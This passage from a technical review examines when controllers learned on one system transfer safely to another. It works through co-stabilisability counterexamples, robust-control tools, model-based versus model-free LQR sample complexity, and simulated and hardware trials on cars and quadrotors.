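| Bounded mismatch in a cascade | They match the reduced model, apart from a tracking error with known limits | One that is safe on the reduced model | Yes | No |
| Domain randomization | They lie within a known distribution | One that stabilises every sampled variant | No | No |
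| Learning on the target | They lie within known ranges | One that is safe on the target | Yes | No |
| Direct robust design | They lie between known extreme cases | None | Yes | Yes |

Schiffer and Janson show that, when the noise is bounded, an engineer who knows narrow enough ranges for a and b can use them to construct a safe linear controller, and so does not need to find one separately.

A small mismatch does not by itself mean that a controller will transfer, even though a mismatch bound looks like the least demanding requirement because it is a single number.

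### Close systems with no common controller

Take the system

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + bu(t)

where b is either δ or −δ, for some small positive δ. With u = Kx, the state is multiplied at each step by 2 + δK in the first case and by 2 − δK in the second. Stability requires both factors to lie between −1 and 1:

- If b = δ, then −3 < δK < −1.
- If b = −δ, then 1 < δK < 3.

No K meets both conditions, because δK would have to be both negative and positive. Making δ smaller does not help. With δ = 0.001, the first system needs a gain between −3,000 and −1,000, and the second a gain between 1,000 and 3,000. The two systems are only 0.002 apart, but a weaker input needs a larger gain, so the gains that stabilise them are far apart. If the source has b = 0.001, the gain −2,000 brings its state to zero in one step. On a target with b = −0.001, the same gain multiplies the state by 4 at every step.

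Two systems are *co-stabilisable* if one controller stabilises both. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues showed that systems can fail this test even when no sign is in doubt. Both systems in their example are chains of n states with an input at the far end. The first state grows by a factor r at each step, and each link has strength v. In the second system, the input also acts directly on the first state, with strength m. They proved that no fixed gain can stabilise both systems unless

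m < (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ

With r = 3 and v = 0.5, the limit is about 0.03 for five states, 0.001 for ten and one millionth for twenty.

The size of the gain explains this. In the first system, the input reaches the unstable state only through the whole chain, so with ten states the gain on that state must exceed a million. In the second system, the same gain also acts through the direct path. If m is 0.001, this changes one coefficient of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial by more than 1,048, but a standard stability test allows a change of less than 1,024.

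It is hard to tell from data which system is present, because the recorded states differ only by the term mu in the first state, which is hard to detect in the noise. With ten states, an m of twice the limit and inputs no larger than the noise, any algorithm needs at least 995,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding a stabilising gain for whichever system it faces. Least squares can easily estimate m to a few decimal places, but stabilising the system requires much more accuracy.

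A controller with memory can sometimes do what a fixed gain cannot. For example, no fixed gain stabilises both

x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) and x(t+1) = −1.5x(t) + u(t)

because K would have to be below −0.5 for the first and above 0.5 for the second. But the controller u(t) = −0.8x(t−1), which uses the previous state, stabilises both. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues proved that for two unstable scalar systems with the same b, a fixed gain works only if their values of a differ by less than 2, while one remembered state extends this to 4. They also proved that a linear controller with memory can stabilise both chains from the 2023 paper. It cannot do so for two chains that differ in the sign of a link, or for b = ±δ.

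### What this means for a transfer claim

Researchers in robust control, which designs one controller for a whole set of possible systems, have long studied this problem. One of their tools is the *gap metric*, a distance designed for comparing systems under feedback. If a controller stabilises one system with a given stability margin, it also stabilises every system whose gap from the first is smaller than that margin. For small δ, the systems with b = δ and b = −δ are also close in this metric, but no single controller stabilises both, because the input is so weak that even the best controller's margin is no larger than the gap.

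Zhang, Nakahira and Qu use another tool, the *small-gain theorem*, to decide how much of a system can stay unknown. They split the system into an unstable part and a stable part. Their algorithm learns the unstable part and treats the stable part as an error. The size of this error, γ, is the largest factor by which it can amplify a steady oscillation. A controller designed for the learned part stabilises the full system for every error of size up to γ exactly when the inputs it produces in response to measurement errors are less than 1/γ times the size of those measurement errors.

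For x(t+1) = 2x(t) + δu(t), the lowest possible amplification is 3/δ, which the gain −1.5/δ achieves. The unknown part must therefore be smaller than δ/3. An error of 0.01 is harmless if δ is 1, but could destabilize the system if δ is 0.01.

An argument that a controller will transfer because the source and target are close must therefore compare ε with how strongly the input affects the unstable states. If the source is this same system and only b is uncertain, ε must be below δ/2 for a single fixed gain to stabilise every possible target. More generally, a proof that a fixed controller will stabilise the target must cover every target consistent with what the engineer knows. If no fixed controller stabilises both of two such targets, no training method can produce such a proof. The engineer must then rule out one of the two or use a controller that keeps learning on the target.

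Even when a common controller exists, the usual design software may not find it. Many robust designs, including those of Li and colleagues and of Lacerda and Silva, use a single quadratic Lyapunov function that must work for every system in the set. Zeng and colleagues report that giving the controller memory does not enlarge the set of problems this approach can solve. In their test with a = 1.2 and one input strength fixed at 1, the approach could handle a second strength of up to 10.99, just below the limit of 11 for fixed gains. A random search over controllers with memory found solutions for larger values.

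### The objection that learning is unnecessary

The exact change of coordinates avoids these problems because the engineer knows the target's A and B. But an engineer who knows these matrices can solve the Riccati equation and get the best gain directly, without a source system or any trials. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, explain that the optimal cost is also a Lyapunov function, so it proves that this gain stabilizes the system. The same function gives ellipses that the state never leaves, and any ellipse that fits inside the safe set also proves safety.

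The transfer theorem in *A Transfer Learning Method for Safety Control of Linear Systems* does not depend on learning either. It requires only a controller that stabilises the source system, so an engineer could compute the gain from the Riccati equation, apply the same change of coordinates and get the same guarantee.

If A and B are unknown, the sceptic can also argue that data are better used to estimate them than for trial and error. Recht (2018) makes this case in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* with experiments on the LQR. The paper mainly compares *model-based* methods, which estimate A and B and then design a controller, with *model-free* methods, which adjust a controller or a cost estimate without modelling how the state moves. With n states, each step of data gives n equations for a model, but only one for a cost estimate.

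Recht's first test was a double integrator, the same kind of system as the cart, in discrete time. One ten-step run with random inputs was enough to estimate the model to three digits, and the resulting controller was almost optimal. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples. Least-squares policy iteration, which is also model-free, did as well as the model-based controller, so not all model-free methods needed so many samples.

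The second test was a simplified data centre with three heat sources in a row, each with its own cooler. At each step, a source's new temperature is 1.01 times its old one, plus a hundredth of each neighbour's temperature, plus the effect of its cooler. Without cooling, the temperatures slowly rise. The test penalises cooling heavily, so if the program estimates the factor of 1.01 for one source as slightly below 1, it may leave that source to overheat. Controllers that treated the estimated model as exact often failed to stabilise the system. A robust design that allowed for the estimation error did much better. Even with ten times as much data, the model-free methods were still far behind, and least-squares policy iteration now did worse than random search. Recht concluded that model-free methods are "sample hungry" and "fail to be safe".

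Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that such gaps exist. They found a family of systems with n states on which a standard model-free method needs about n times as much data as a model-based one to estimate the cost of a given controller. They also compared a model-based method with policy gradient for finding the best gain, using N runs of T steps each on systems with n states and d inputs. The table below gives the excess costs, leaving out constants. Its last column is for n = 10, d = 2 and T = 10.

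| Method | Excess cost | Runs needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, best correction for randomness | d²n/N | 2 |
| Policy gradient, common correction | Tdn²/N | 100 |
| Policy gradient, almost no correction | T²dn³/N | 10,000 |

The corrections subtract a predicted cost from the recorded one to reduce the effect of chance on each update. Tu and Recht gave policy gradient exact predictions, which a real program would have to estimate. They also proved that no method can improve on the model-based rate by more than a constant factor when the system has at most half as many inputs as states.

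These theorems cover an easy class of problems, in which the system is stable without control, inputs are not penalized, and an input can cancel the current state's effect on the next state. Tu and Recht chose this class because policy gradient is certain to converge on it. The results hold only as N becomes large, and they do not include a safe set. On an unstable target, the model-based method's random inputs would also be dangerous.

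The number of samples also matters much less on a risk-free source. If the source is a simulator, the only drawback of 10,000 times as many runs may be a longer wait. But a linear simulator contains A and B, so the engineer can put them into the Riccati equation without running the simulator. The second argument is therefore strongest when the source is a real machine, and the first is strongest when the source is a set of equations.

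### Does learning help with unknown dynamics?

One argument for learning is that it can handle what a model leaves out, since no model is complete. Researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology, for example, combine their transfer method with an algorithm for learning uncertain dynamics. The argument doesn't apply to a linear plant with a known model, because nothing is left to learn. If A and B are only slightly wrong, the system is still linear, and Recht recommends estimating them, bounding the error and computing a robust controller. This approach uses machine learning to fit the model, but not to find the controller by trial and error.

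A nonlinear remainder can also be harmless. Suppose the target is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + cx(t)³

with the safe set |x| ≤ 1. The controller u = −1.2x leaves only cx³. If c is 0.1, the next state is at most a tenth of the current one, so the engineer needs only a bound on the remainder. If c is 1.5, a state of 0.9 goes to 1.09, outside the safe set. Cancelling the cubic term would prevent this, but the program first has to learn it, from the target or from a source that has the same term.

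Vernade and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a simulated running robot with six joints. They model each joint as a linear system plus a disturbance that contains all the nonlinear effects. A reinforcement learning algorithm plans the movement, and an *adaptive controller*, which adjusts its own parameters during operation, makes the joints follow the plan. They report that the combination performs well and keeps adapting when the joint dynamics change. Learning is useful here, but the robot as a whole is nonlinear, and good performance in simulation does not prove safety.

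### Does a different cost or a constraint require learning?

The Riccati equation applies only to quadratic costs. A company may instead want to minimise fuel use, which could be proportional to the size of the input rather than its square. The best controller is then generally nonlinear. But if the linear model is known and the cost is convex, standard software can find the best sequence of inputs by convex optimisation, without trial and error. Recht also notes that engineers choose the cost and can often choose one that is easy to minimise.

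Learning is easier to justify when the goal is hard to express in this way, such as running as far as possible in a given time. These tasks usually also involve nonlinear machines. A controller trained for a special cost function may also lose its advantage when transferred, because the change of coordinates does not preserve optimality.

Constraints are a better reason to doubt the Riccati solution. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) describes the constrained LQR as very difficult even with a known model, and Schiffer and Janson note that it has no closed-form solution. In their 2024 paper, they add that the best safe linear controller can be far worse than the best safe controller of any kind.

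Unequal limits show why. Suppose the system is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

with disturbances of up to 0.4, and the state must stay between −2.4 and 0.7. To respect the upper limit, a linear controller needs a gain of about −0.77 or stronger. It then has to react just as strongly to negative states, where a gain of −0.49 would be safe. A nonlinear controller can use the weaker gain below zero and brake harder only near the upper limit.

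The reply is right that the best controller is nonlinear, even for a linear plant with a known model, but that doesn't mean a program has to learn it by trial and error. *Receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control, plans a short sequence of inputs that respects the constraints, applies the first one, measures the new state and plans again. Truncated linear controllers are a simpler option. Training on a source without constraints would not find the best constrained controller, because nothing in that training depends on the constraints.

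Learning can still reduce the computation needed for planning. A plan that looks only a few steps ahead needs an estimate of the cost after its last step, and a better estimate allows a shorter plan. Recht describes a method by Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli that learns this estimate from experience. The method assigns each state the cost the machine recorded when it was last there, and assigns infinite cost to states the machine has never visited. Every plan must therefore end in a state that the machine has already reached safely. After a few laps, the method drove a radio-controlled car around a track better than a human operator. But the method learns on the target and needs a safe first run.

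### Is it worth reusing a trained controller?

For a linear plant, reusing a controller on a new machine saves little, even when the controller took a long time to train. The input conversion in *Model-based adaptation for sample efficient transfer in reinforcement learning control* requires the matrices of both systems, which a program must first estimate.

For example, let the source be x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and the target x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + 0.5u(t). The source's best gain for Q = R = 1 is −0.79. The conversion changes the gain to −2.19 so that the target moves in the same way as the source. A run from x = 1 then has a cost of 6.93. Solving the Riccati equation for the target directly gives a gain of −1.87 and a cost of 6.61, which is about 5% lower. The direct solution also requires less information because it doesn't use the source.

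Reuse makes more sense for nonlinear systems, where training can take hours and the optimal controller can't be found by solving a Riccati equation. *Safe Transfer-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Optimal Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Xiao and Wu, 2024) develops a transfer method for nonlinear industrial processes because of their long training times and heavy computation. For a linear plant, an engineer might still want to keep a controller that operators know and trust. A change of coordinates can add a safety guarantee without retraining, but the engineer must know the new machine's A and B, and the transferred controller will behave differently from the original near the limits.

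## What tests in simulation and on machines have shown

A test in a simulator that uses the same equations as a proof can reveal a programming error or a time step that is too long, but it cannot show whether the proof applies to a real machine. To show that, the test must include something the proof leaves out, such as a tyre losing its grip, a gust of wind or a wrong value for the mass.

### The vehicle studies from Harbin

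Harbin Institute of Technology tested its 2024 transfer method in simulations of *lateral stability control*, in which the controller must keep a car from sliding sideways or spinning. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues also used simulations to check their geometric theory. *A Transfer Learning Method for Safety Control of Linear Systems* adds a vehicle control case study for the version with actuator limits. These studies are evidence that engineers can compute the transferred controllers and that the controllers work on vehicle models. However, a simulated car poses no hazard. If the simulation uses exactly the same matrices A and B as the controller, the theorem's assumptions about the dynamics hold automatically, so a violation of its guarantees would point to a mistake in the proof or the program.

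A car's lateral stability is a hard case for a linear theorem because the linear model is least accurate in dangerous conditions. The two main state variables are the sideslip angle, between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, and the yaw rate, which is how fast it turns. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) define the safe set as an ellipse in the plane of these two variables, inside which the car can still recover.

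The linear model assumes that a tyre's sideways force is proportional to its slip angle. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2021), by a different group, gives the mass, dimensions and tyre stiffness of a HongQi electric car. With these figures, the linear model is stable without control at every constant speed, so the simulated car recovers from any slide once its wheels are straight. At 20 metres per second in the model, turning the front wheels by 0.1 radians produces a steady sideways acceleration of 13.8 m/s², or 1.4 times gravity. Ordinary road tyres can deliver at most about 1 times gravity on dry asphalt, and far less on ice.

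A simulation with linear tyres would therefore let this car take corners that no real car could. A test of the theorem's assumptions would need simulated tyres whose force levels off, or which have less grip than the controller expects. With front steering alone, the car has one input for two states, so a transferred controller exists only for some maps. Braking the left and right wheels differently would add a second input.

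### When the dynamics change after the transfer

Early work on transferring learned controllers aimed to reduce the trials needed on the new machine. Held and colleagues pointed out in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) that this work had not examined a controller's first run in a new environment, before any adaptation. Their method keeps damage within a limit while learning in the new environment. In 2020, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a safety critic, which estimates how likely an action is to end in failure, and used it to restrict the actions a program could try in a later task. *Protective Policy Transfer* (2020) trains a second controller on the source solely to keep the robot out of unsafe states, along with a model that estimates how safe the robot is. The method coped with large modelling errors in four simulated problems, but behaved cautiously and performed the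 task less well. It reduces unsafe trials but does not rule them out.

Later researchers developed the guide-and-student scheme, but mismatch between source and target remains a problem. In *Sample-efficient Transfer Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Reward Shaping and Policy-Ratio Reweighting Strategy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that it often makes training oscillate and performance decline. They apply their method to changing lanes on a motorway.

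Zubia and colleagues tested how changes in the dynamics affect a guide. They disturbed its actions during training so that it would learn to tolerate such changes. One version mixes random noise into the actions. At a noise level of 29%, for example, the robot's action is 71% the guide's output and 29% noise. In another, an adversary chooses the disturbance to maximize the safety cost. A third rewards the guide for varying its actions.

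The tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a small robot has to avoid hazards. The robot's dynamics are nonlinear. Zubia and colleagues ran each guide with 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its training value, and recorded the expected safety cost of a run:

| Task | Cost budget | No disturbance in training, worst case (average) | 29% random noise, worst case (average) | Lowest worst case, random or adversarial noise |
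|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805 (317) | 3.2 (0.1) | 2.3 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863 (269) | 96 (18) | 91 |
| Eight hazards and eight movable obstacles | 25 | 537 (89) | 859 (168) | 90 |

The guides trained without disturbances exceeded their budgets by factors of 21 to 161 in the worst case, which supports Zubia and colleagues' criticism of guarantees that assume unchanged dynamics. In the first task, two guides trained with noise stayed within the budget for all 64 combinations. In the other two tasks, no guide trained with random or adversarial noise did so, and in the third, 29% noise made the results worse. The table can't show which noise level is best, because Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides.

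Zubia and colleagues prove that a guide is safe on the target if it is safe under all dynamics within a distance δ of the source's. They define δ as the distance to the most different target that could occur, so the result follows almost directly. The difficulty is finding such a guide. They note that a formula linking the noise level to δ exists only in special cases, and the costs in the second and third tasks show that their guides did not meet the theorem's condition.

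They then used a guide to train a student in the second task, with 1.5 times the original mass and half the original friction. When the guide had been trained under 29% noise, the student's training was almost completely safe from the first round, which was not the case with a guide trained without noise or with no guide. In the first task, however, the guide trained under 29% noise protected a student very badly under the worst dynamics, even though the guide was nearly always safe on its own.

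The guide takes over only after a safety cost has occurred, so it cannot prevent the first violation. That may be acceptable for a robot that brushes against a soft obstacle, but not for a crane whose first collision could kill someone.

### A small robot and a full-size car

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested constrained learning on two physical vehicles. Their controller adds repulsive terms to the learned input. These terms push the vehicle away from a limit as it gets closer. A look-ahead step predicts the next ten states and checks them against the constraints, which may change over time.

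One of their simulations uses a linear system, a point mass with two states that neither grow nor decay without control. In 500 runs with fixed limits, their method and an earlier one based on a barrier transformation were always safe. When the limits tightened during the run, their method is reported as 100% safe and the earlier one as at most 95%. In the published setup, the state is outside the new limits at the moment they change, so these figures must leave out that moment. They could not apply the earlier method directly to obstacles because it needs an invertible barrier function.

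In a nonlinear simulation with obstacles between the vehicle and its target, three standard constrained RL algorithms collided in 80% to 83.5% of runs. The new method collided in 23% of runs without the look-ahead step. With that step, it never collided but reached the target in only 59.5% of runs. Zhang, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their robustness theorem did not apply here, because they had not estimated the model error accurately and had placed some obstacles without considering what the vehicle could physically do.

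In the first physical test, the controller, trained offline, drove a small robot with two driven wheels along a path at 0.7 metres per second. A real vehicle moving along the same path at 0.3 metres per second served as the obstacle. The robot avoided and overtook it at all three spacings of the path's reference points. Three versions of model predictive control also avoided the vehicle, but stayed behind it when the points were close together. The learned controller took 0.04 milliseconds per decision, whereas the others averaged 94 to 140 milliseconds, close to or above the 100-millisecond control step. In a further test, a person steered the other vehicle into the robot's way by remote control, and the robot avoided it.

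The second machine was the HongQi car, which had to follow a path within road boundaries. A controller trained offline did this, and further learning on the moving car reduced its errors. In another run, the controller learned while steering the car around obstacles whose positions it received in advance. The car's speed varied, which made its steering dynamics strongly nonlinear.

These trials show that learning on a full-size car is possible, but Zhang, Peng and colleagues give no violation rate over repeated drives. Their theorem does not explain the good results either. It assumes a model error of at most ε per step and a constant L that limits how far two states can move apart in one step. The predicted state can then be wrong by

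ε(L^j − 1)/(L − 1)

after j steps. The theorem concludes that the state ends up in a set whose radius is the limit of this expression as j grows, and that limit is finite only if L is below 1. On both vehicles, two states that differ only in position stay equally far apart under equal inputs, so L is at least 1. The set is then unbounded, and the conclusion holds for any motion at all.

### Hardware trials in 2026

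In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) tested a certified linear controller on nonlinear machines. They computed a gain and a forward-invariant ellipsoid from a linear model, with limits on states and inputs. Unlike Lacerda and Silva's design, theirs did not account for errors in the model. They compared this controller with two neural networks, one of them trained with noise in its measurements and actions.

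All three controllers worked on a real pole balanced on a cart, even with a powerful fan blowing at it. Without the fan, the linear controller took at least 953 of the 1,000 time steps to settle, while the network trained with noise took at most 85. The three controllers performed about equally well in the manufacturer's detailed simulator of a quadrotor. On the real quadrotor, flown in a cage, the linear controller was slower than the others, and it failed with the fan on. Curcio and colleagues attribute this to differences between the linear model and the machine, combined with the disturbance. The certificate was correct for the linear model, but the real flight did not meet the certificate's assumptions.

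Curcio and colleagues trained the networks on a small region of starting states, tested them on random simulated scenarios, and enlarged the region after each success. The final check gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios would lead to a violation or to poor performance. About 460 scenarios in a row without either are enough to support such a claim. The verified region was 6.14 times as large as the linear controller's for the cart-pole and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's ratio is larger because it has 12 state variables, while the cart-pole has four. In both cases, the region is about 57% wider along each axis on average.

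The networks succeeded in the disturbed flights even though their certificate covers only the simulated scenarios, which did not include the fan. Conversely, an early network that had passed the check on the smaller region failed to stabilise the cart-pole when Curcio and colleagues deployed it.

Adding a learned correction to the certified linear gain did not preserve its safety. In simulation, this combination violated the constraints in about 5% of cart-pole scenarios and 15% of quadrotor scenarios, even inside the region where the gain alone was certified. The proof covered only the closed loop with the gain alone, and the correction changed that loop. Curcio and colleagues did not try this combination on hardware. For the physical tests, they report tracking errors and completion times but no violation rates.

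Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) counted violations in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*. Their training automatically adjusts the penalty for approaching obstacles to bring a measure of the worst approach below 0.35, which corresponds to a clearance of about 26 centimetres. They prove that, under certain conditions, training in the simulator indefinitely would eventually produce policies arbitrarily close to meeting this limit. In 10,240 simulated test scenarios, each with an obstacle between start and goal, the measure averaged 0.57, above the limit, and the quadrotor collided in 0.44% of scenarios.

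The same tests show why a success rate can't replace a count of violations. Tan and colleagues count a run as successful if the quadrotor reaches its goal, even if it flew through an obstacle. With a weak fixed penalty, 100% of runs were successful, but 99% included a collision.

In a more detailed simulator, the quadrotor's centre entered an obstacle by up to 9.7 centimetres. A real quadrotor then flew ten of the same cases without entering any obstacle. On a harder course with 12 legs, it reached every goal but entered an obstacle by 8 centimetres on one leg. This was not necessarily a crash, because the policy was avoiding virtual cylinders whose shapes the physical obstacles only approximated. Errors of this size had already appeared in the detailed simulator, and enlarging the obstacles by 10 centimetres during training might have prevented the intrusion.

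In another drone trial, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used domain randomization, varying thrust, drag and delays in training, and let some simulated obstacles move towards the drone. The policy kept a small real drone clear of obstacles and inside its arena. Its violation rate during the simulated training was low but not zero.

*Race to Recovery* (2026) studies loss of grip in cars, a hazard that a linear tyre model leaves out. A program learned to race in a simulator where tyres could slide, discovered drifting on its own, and then learned to recover a car from loss of control. The simulator included measured properties of the real car, actuator delay and randomized parameters. In 179 runs on a small physical racing car, divided between the two controllers, the transferred policy kept its advantage over a conventional steering controller. The real car repeatedly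 lost its grip, which makes the evidence stronger than a single demonstration, but the result is experimental and does not prove that any set of states is safe.

### No violation observed and no violation possible

If n independent runs contain no violation and n is large, an engineer can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. Tan and colleagues' ten flights without a violation are too few for this approximation, and an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1,000 test runs for each trained policy, in which a simulated quadrotor had to stay below a ceiling and between two walls. All the runs were safe. These tests alone would put each policy's violation rate below about 0.3% for starting states like those tested.

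Even a large number of runs without failure is evidence of safety only under the conditions tested. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains drones to avoid collisions without a safety filter during flight. In simulation, three drones had no collisions, but with 16 drones the same training gave a collision rate of 7%. When the training put less emphasis on imitating the filter, the rate for 16 drones rose to 36%, while three drones still had no collisions.

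A proof can rule out violations entirely, which no number of test runs can do, but only while its assumptions hold. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested one filter that met the assumptions and one that might not, both in Safety-Gymnasium. The first checked each proposed action by simulating what would follow, and no violations occurred during training. The second used a learned estimate of safety, which could be wrong, and it greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them. On a physical machine, the first filter would also depend on an imperfect model, so it could make mistakes too.

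*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) demonstrates its method on a hovering quadcopter. Engineers first certify a finite number of stabilising feedback laws, each of which keeps the same safe set forward invariant. The program then learns only which law to use and when, so even its worst choices are safe.

The scalar system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with the safe set |x| ≤ 1 illustrates the principle. If the program can choose between gains of −0.5, −0.9 and −1.2, each step multiplies the state by 0.7, 0.3 or 0, so no sequence of choices can take it out of the safe set. If the real system has a coefficient of 1.6 instead of 1.2, the factors become 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4. A program that keeps choosing −0.5 because it uses the least input would then drive the state out of the safe set, even though that gain was certified.
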